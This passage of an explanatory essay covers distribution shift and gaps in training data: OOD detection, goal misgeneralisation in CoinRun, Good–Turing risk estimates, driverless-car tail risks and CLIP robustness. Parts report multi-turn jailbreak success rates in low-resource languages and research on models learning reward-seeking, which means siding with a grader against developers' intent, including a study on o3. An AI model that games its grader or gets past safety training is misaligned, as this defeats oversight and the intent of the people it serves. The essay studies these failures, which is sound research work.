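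Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce something it has learned to refuse. They cite a test in which about 83 percent of Swahili jailbreaks worked on a 2023 model. By 2026, developers had largely stopped jailbreaks consisting of a single translated message, but jailbreaks spread over a conversation still produced harmful responses 42 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model and the language. The researchers argue that developers fixed what was easy to test, and that catching the rest requires conversations reviewed by native speakers, and such conversations are scarce. This explanation is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because companies also train on private data that outsiders can't inspect.

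### Training a detector on invented text

When developers can't cover every kind of text, they can try to detect the kinds they haven't covered. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write examples of unfamiliar text. They then trained a smaller model to sort inputs into three groups: acceptable, harmful and unfamiliar. The table shows how often a detector accepted unfamiliar text as familiar when its threshold accepted 95 percent of familiar text, so lower is better.

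| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Best detector trained only on familiar text | Trained with generated examples | Trained with real unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Answers about sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
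| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Answers involving discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated text was as good as real text for recognising maths problems, which look nothing like online comments. It was much less useful for telling one kind of harmful answer from another. Like Yang and colleagues' image networks, these detectors performed worst on new classes from a familiar domain. In the third row, the training also reduced the model's accuracy on its original task from 83.5 to 68.9 percent.

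Accuracy on familiar text changes depending on which unfamiliar data set is tested, which implies that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. If so, the results show that a language model can imitate a kind of unfamiliar text the designers have in mind, but not how well the detector would do on a kind nobody had thought of.

### An agent that learned to run right

An agent that meets a novel input can go on acting skilfully towards the wrong goal, whereas a classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the agent's failure goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, and uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful behaviour and training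 makes it more likely.

In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one mattered.

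A success rate can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent was mostly collecting coins that happened to be on its way, and it ran past the others.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. As that share rose, the agents pursued the coin more often and misgeneralised less. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent learned to find the coin anywhere in a level after training with it placed only in the rightmost 20 percent of each level. The training data still had a large gap, with no coins in the other 80 percent, but it was enough to include levels in which the agent could reach the wall without getting the coin.

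### Choosing levels by regret

A few training levels with the coin away from the wall may not be enough if training is imperfect. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and lies away from the wall in 0.5 percent of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.005 points per level on average. If training stops whenever an agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent. If the coin lies away from the wall in 90 percent of the levels the agent meets after training, and the agent misses all of those coins, it loses 0.9 points per level on average.

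In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some agent that pursues the wrong goal will pass as nearly optimal. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. If G(π, θ) is the regret of agent π in level θ, training looks for the agent that makes the largest regret as small as possible:

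min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ).

One program searches for levels with high regret while the agent trains on them. Once the agent has learned to run right, levels with the coin elsewhere have a regret of 1, so the search concentrates on them without anyone having to know in advance that the wall is a problem. The search also avoids the mistake of collecting data wherever errors are most common. If a coin is walled in and no agent could reach it, practising on that level would be pointless. The agent scores 0 there, but the regret is also 0, so the search passes over the level.

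Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose largest regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. They tested the idea with a simulated mouse searching a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced mice that went to the corner. Existing regret-based methods made this less common but didn't always prevent it, because their search for high-regret levels is imperfect.

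The theorem requires that the level generator can put the cheese elsewhere and that the reward is correct when it does. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze. But a company that trains an agent to write software or answer medical questions often has to rely on automatic tests or another model to assign rewards, and these are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

### Can varied training teach an agent to seek reward?

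More varied training might even make things worse when the reward is imperfect, because an agent could learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whether or not its designers would want it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers predict that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis from a simpler model, in which even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

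A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has 30 training steps, divided equally between its environments. In each environment, it chooses between a habit that works only there, which starts with a weight of 1, and seeking reward, which starts with a weight of 0.001. It chooses in proportion to these weights. Each training step doubles the weight of the habit for the environment where it takes place. The step multiplies the weight of seeking reward by only 1.5, but in every environment, because the same reasoning applies to all of them.

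| Environments | Steps in each | Final weight of a local habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 192 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 192 |
| 5 | 6 | 64 | 192 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

With one environment, the model hardly ever thinks about reward. With ten, it nearly always does, although the total training is the same.

The same calculation applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user asked. It explains why variety in training would favour general strategies over habits that work only in some settings, as it did when agents learned to pursue the coin. Which general strategy a model ends up learning depends on how common each is at the start and how reliably each earns reward.

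Designers could separate reaching the coin from running to the wall by building levels in which only the coin earned a reward, but they can't separate doing the right thing from reward-seeking in the same way. A perfect reward-seeker does whatever earns the most, so no training level can give a higher reward for doing the right thing. Both strategies get the same score when the grader is right, and reward-seeking scores higher when the grader is wrong. Better grading removes the cases in which reward-seeking scores higher, but it doesn't make the two strategies distinguishable.

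Engineers can still try to tell them apart after training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They fine-tuned each version on invented documents to teach it that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. The four versions came from early to late stages of a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training, according to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Later versions sided more with the grader.

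The result suggests that this run made the model more of a reward-seeker. It is weak evidence about the effect of variety, because the researchers compared stages of one run, not runs with different numbers of environments. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported no such change. Olmo's training was presumably smaller and less varied than o3's, which would fit the prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then measure how often each copy sides with its grader.

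## How much risk is left after the known gaps are filled?

Suppose a driverless-car company records a million encounters with other road users and obstacles, sorts them into kinds, and trains its cars on every kind. Some later encounters will still be of a kind that isn't in the records. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter is one of them:

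chance of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

If 2,000 kinds appear exactly once in the million records, the chance is about 0.2 percent, or one encounter in 500.

This works because if one record is removed at random, its kind is absent from the other 999,999 only if it was one of the 2,000 records whose kind appeared once, which has a 0.2 percent chance. The next encounter has about the same chance of being a new kind. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet observed.

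### How slowly the unseen share falls

More data makes unseen kinds less likely, but the rate depends on how quickly kinds become rare. Suppose they follow a power law with exponent s, so that the probability of the j-th most common kind is proportional to 1/jˢ. After n observations, the company has probably seen most kinds with a probability above 1/n, which means those down to a rank of about n^(1/s). Adding up the probabilities of all the rarer kinds gives a total that shrinks as

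n^(−(s−1)/s).

| Exponent s | Data needed to halve the chance of an unseen kind | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

The company can estimate s from its own records. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that under a power law, the share of observed kinds that appear only once approaches 1/s. If the 2,000 single sightings are among 4,000 kinds, s is about 2, and if they are among 2,500 kinds, it is about 1.25. Over the next million encounters, the paper's formula predicts about 1,660 new kinds in the first case and 1,850 in the second. These predictions are close, but reducing the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent takes 4 million encounters in total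 in the first case and 32 million in the second.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a fixed percentage for every possible distribution. The Good–Turing estimate works when there are many rare kinds, as in a power law, but fails when each kind is, say, half as common as the one before. In that case only a few kinds appear exactly once, and how many do is mostly luck. Safety work can tolerate this failure because the unseen share is then tiny.

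### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that the world doesn't change. Neither assumption is quite true of roads. One flood can produce 300 encounters with deep water in an afternoon, so deep water doesn't count as a kind seen once, even though the company has recorded only one flood. Counting the separate days or storms in which each kind appears, instead of individual encounters, would partly correct this. The records can't correct for later changes, such as a new vehicle going on sale next year.

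The estimate also depends on how people divide encounters into kinds. If the supermarket sorts its photographs only by fruit and packaging, it may have hundreds of each combination, and the estimate would then be zero even though no photograph was taken under yellow light. If staff described each photograph down to the position of every fruit, no two would be alike and the estimate would be 100 percent. The 0.2 percent figure accounts only for the dimensions people have listed, so it can't reveal one they missed.

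The cars won't always fail when they meet an unseen kind, either. If they handle nine out of ten of these encounters correctly, they fail in 0.02 percent of all encounters instead of 0.2 percent, or 200 times per million. Some of those failures will be harmless and others could kill someone, so a company needs to know how often its cars fail on new kinds and how severe the failures are.

### The heavy tail of driving

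Koopman has argued since 2018 that driverless cars face a very large number of very rare hazards. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each fleet drives a billion test miles, and engineers then fix everything they have seen.

| | Kinds of surprise | Miles between surprises of one kind | Share of kinds seen in testing | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
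|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fleet | 100 | 100 million | Nearly all, about 10 times each | Very many, if every fix works |
| Second fleet | 100,000 | 100 billion | About 1% | 1.01 million |

The second fleet's engineers have made about a thousand repairs and reduced future surprises by 1 percent. Both fleets had the same safety record before the repairs, so the record couldn't have shown which one testing would help. The Good–Turing estimate could have, because it uses the share of surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once to estimate the share of future surprises that will be new. Almost no kind has appeared exactly once in the first fleet, but about 990 of the second fleet's 1,000 surprises are of such kinds, so about 99 percent of its future surprises will be new.

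The example shows what a heavy tail would do, but driving may not have one this extreme. The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane can handle a sofa, a fallen tree and an elephant without a separate repair for each. The number of kinds therefore depends partly on the model, because a general rule it learns may cover thousands of kinds that an engineer would list separately.

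Koopman doubts that this will be enough. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop and then go when a pedestrian is leaning on a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. The car may get this wrong even after it has encountered thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs. He thinks it could easily take a decade to catch enough such cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if it is possible at all.

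Koopman adds that retraining may fail even after engineers have identified a hazard, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. That case is weak support for a claim about training data, because in its recall report, Waymo attributed the trouble to a conflict between priorities. Koopman's definition rules out such design faults because it counts any mistake by a car without an equipment defect as a case of too little training.

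### Why training data can't provide a guarantee

The Good–Turing estimate applies when the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data. When that distribution changes, no analysis of the training data can put an upper limit on the error without a further assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple proof. Suppose that a set of inputs A never occurs in training, and that two possible worlds produce identical training data but have opposite yes-or-no answers on A. The same training produces the same model in both worlds, so each answer it gives on A is right in one and wrong in the other. If A makes up 10 percent of inputs in use, the model's error must be at least 5 percent in one of the two worlds.

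People usually reply that the real world isn't so perverse, and they are right, but the reply is an assumption about how training relates to use. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions are enough for a learner that has labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. They considered three:

1. The inputs in the two settings are similar.
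2. Some model of the type being trained has a low error in both settings.
3. The same input has the same correct answer in both settings.

They proved that the third assumption, covariate shift, which many methods rely on, isn't sufficient when combined with only one of the others. They also found that the common practice of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs can greatly improve a model on one task and make it much worse on another, even when the two tasks look identical from the data.

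Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask what can still be guaranteed about a learner's performance without such assumptions. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool developed at large hospitals for use in rural areas that have supplied no data. If the large hospitals all have identical patients and the rural patients are very different, there is no guarantee that anything learned at the hospitals will apply in rural areas. They therefore set a relative goal. The tool must do nearly as well in the new place as the worst candidate rule that no hospital's data has ruled out.

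Filling a gap improves the guarantee by eliminating rules, but only for inputs that the eliminated rules got wrong. For example, the worst of the four rules that fitted the photographs of netted lemons is wrong about every loose lemon, so the guarantee is at first worthless for loose lemons. Adding one labelled loose lemon eliminates the two rules that require netting. The two that remain are right about loose lemons, so the guarantee becomes useful for them. It is still worthless for netted tomatoes, because one of the remaining rules accepts anything in netting.

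Dwork and colleagues also prove that allowing a rule to fail at a few hospitals greatly reduces the data needed. In the worst case, the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to k if the rule must do well at all k hospitals, but stops growing with k if it may fail at 1 percent of them. With 1,000 hospitals, this reduces the number roughly tenfold, but more rules meet the looser requirement, so the guarantee is weaker.

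A more encouraging theorem requires the two settings to match only in what matters. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a true rule and a model that each depend on at most k of an input's n features. If those features have the same distribution in training and in use, the model's error in use will probably be at most ε, after a number of examples roughly proportional to

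(d + k log n) ÷ ε,

where d measures how flexible the model is. All the other features can change in any way. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, going from a thousand features to a million merely doubles the second term.

The match has to include the features that the model uses, not just those in the true rule. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. A model that answers correctly when that pixel is red and incorrectly when it is yellow would fit the training data perfectly. They argue for preferring rules that depend on few features, which would exclude this one. But nobody has shown that large neural networks reliably learn such rules, and engineers have no simple way to tell which features a network uses.

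The theorem also covers conditions that are rare in training but not absent. If night scenes make up 10 percent of inputs in use but 0.1 percent of the training data, they are 100 times rarer in training, and the guarantee needs about 100 times as many examples. Collecting night scenes directly would take far fewer examples.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Training data often contains several spurious features, and engineers may know about only one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on others. They showed this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, an image dataset they built in which the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car.

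A linear model shows how this happens. The correct answer equals the car's shape, which is coded as 1 or −1. Background and object have the same value as shape in every training picture, and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the three. Training again picks the smallest weights that fit. The last two columns show the model's predictions for a car whose correct answer is 1.

| Varied independently in training | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Weight on object | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
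|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Background | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background and object | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Varying the background in the training data removes the model's weight on it, but half of that weight moves to the object. A misleading object used to leave the prediction on the correct side of zero, but now it brings the prediction to zero, which favors neither answer. An engineer who tested only with new backgrounds would see the improvement and miss this new failure.

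Real networks also do much worse when several cues mislead at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 given ordinary training on UrbanCars was 98.5 percent accurate on pictures like those in training. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background conflicted with the car, by 10.1 when the accompanying object did, and by 61.4 when both did. Testing each cue separately would have greatly underestimated the drop when both conflicted.

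The existing method Sebra reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds to 3.8 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose to 14.8. This matches the pattern Li and colleagues describe, although Sebra's results varied so much between runs that the rise could be chance. *Peel, Don't Whack* introduces Peel, which starts from a list of cues to remove. With a list written by hand, accuracy fell by no more than 2.1 points in any of the three tests. People can therefore avoid the dilemma when they know all the cues. For unknown cues, Malarkkan and colleagues warn that hidden confounders stay in the data after curation and carry over into later steps, including augmentation.

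### Do web-scale training sets close the gaps?

Perhaps engineers don't need to find every gap if they train on enough varied data. The best early evidence for this came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both were 76.2 percent accurate on ImageNet's test photographs, but on sketches of the same classes, CLIP was 60.2 percent accurate and the ResNet 25.2 percent.

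In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons why models trained this way are robust, including the amount of data, the captions and the training method. The variety of the training images explained most of the robustness, and the other factors explained little or none of it.

Sketches may not have been novel to CLIP, since the web contains many of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower possibility, that near-copies of the test images explain CLIP's accuracy, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed web images that were closer to the test images than anything in ImageNet is, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies weren't the main explanation.

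However, their method left many less similar sketches and paintings in the training data. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed such styles altogether by training only on natural photographs. CLIP lost much of its advantage on the missing styles. So CLIP can recognise a sketch unlike any in its training data, but much of this ability depends on having seen other sketches.

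Results from 2025 and 2026 are similar. The large web-trained network in the LAION-C tests did far worse on distortions that rarely occur online than on ordinary pictures. DINOv2 was much better at detecting images from other domains than at detecting new classes within a specialised domain.

The power law gives a rough estimate of how much a larger dataset helps. LAION-2B has about 2,000 times as many images as ImageNet. If both were random samples from the same world, the chance of encountering an unseen kind would fall by a factor of about 45 for s = 2, but less than 5 for s = 1.25. The actual benefit may be greater, because the web includes styles and subjects that ImageNet's designers left out. But the benefit may be close to zero for a factory whose parts nobody has photographed.

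Web-scale training probably fills most gaps in subjects that people often photograph or write about, so filling them by hand would be wasteful. Engineers can instead focus on conditions that are rare online, private, or newer than the training data.

### Detection, fallback and near misses

Inputs that are still unfamiliar after the known gaps are filled have to be handled some other way. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of Koopman's argument, concluded that self-driving cars need a way to detect surprises as well as more training. Plaut makes a similar case for AI agents in general in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it should notice that it is uncertain, ask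 a person, and do nothing risky until it gets an answer.

Some theorists define learning so that the learner may reject inputs it can't handle. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one such definition, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner sees unlabelled inputs from the new setting and must either produce an accurate model or reject the inputs. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the learner is allowed to reject.

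Better coverage makes novel inputs rarer, so a detector has fewer of them to find among the familiar ones. The table assumes a million inputs and a detector that catches 95 percent of the novel ones. Its two false-alarm rates are roughly those that Yang and colleagues measured on foreign images, the first for a narrowly trained network and the second for DINOv2.

| Share of inputs that are novel | False-alarm rate | Novel inputs missed | Total alarms | Alarms that are real |
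|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 1,000 | 264,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.2% | 25% | 100 | 251,400 | 0.8% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 100 | 11,880 | 16% |

Filling gaps cuts the number of missed inputs to a tenth, but it hardly reduces the number of alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred alarms is now real. People who answer them would probably stop paying attention, so the detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate as coverage improves. Broad training can help too, as in the third row, though Dietterich warns that what large general-purpose models have learned may be unreliable.

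The third row may be too optimistic, because the inputs that remain after engineers fill the obvious gaps are likely to be subtle. Plaut reports an experiment on CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the wall instead of collecting the coin. The agent could ask for help, and an expert would then take over for the rest of the level. Two established approaches, comparing several models and measuring distance from familiar inputs, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, apparently because a small coin in a new place didn't look unusual enough. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next move worked better. Asking at random moments during play also did well, because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing and so was more likely to ask. But asking at random moments would be little use if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate damage.

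A robotaxi can still fail after it detects a problem and calls a remote assistant. According to Koopman, the assistant must understand the scene, which may include events from before the call, and have enough time and control to resolve it. The assistant must also avoid mistakes that the car can't correct, like the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

An automatic fallback can act sooner than one that needs a person. In his 2018 talk, Koopman describes pairing a learned "doer" with a simpler "checker" that engineers write and verify by traditional methods. The checker defines a region of safe behaviour, deliberately a little too small, and intervenes if the doer is about to leave it. A rule about speed and distance can prevent a collision with any kind of object, so one rule covers many gaps. But the object still has to be detected, and Koopman's slides leave open how to validate learned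 perception.

The safe action also depends on the setting. A shop till can always call an attendant, but a car that stops on a freeway creates a new hazard. When no action is safe, the only reliable fallback may be to keep the system out of the situation.

By studying near misses, engineers can learn about remaining gaps before anyone is hurt. In a simple near miss, a car passes closer to a cyclist than its safety margin allows. Dietterich describes another kind that is easier to overlook. A car's log shows that it stayed the required two metres from pedestrians, but it did so only because one of them saw it coming and jumped away. To find such cases, engineers have to ask what would have happened if the other person hadn't reacted.

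More training data is the right fix for some near misses, such as those involving a new type of vehicle. If a new kind of obstruction hid a pedestrian, Dietterich suggests making the car more cautious when its view is uncertain, or adding a sensor that can see past the obstruction. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they also improve the estimate of the remaining risk. If most kinds of near miss in a year's log appear only once, engineers should expect many of next year's near misses to be of new kinds, even if they have fixed the cause of every one in the log.
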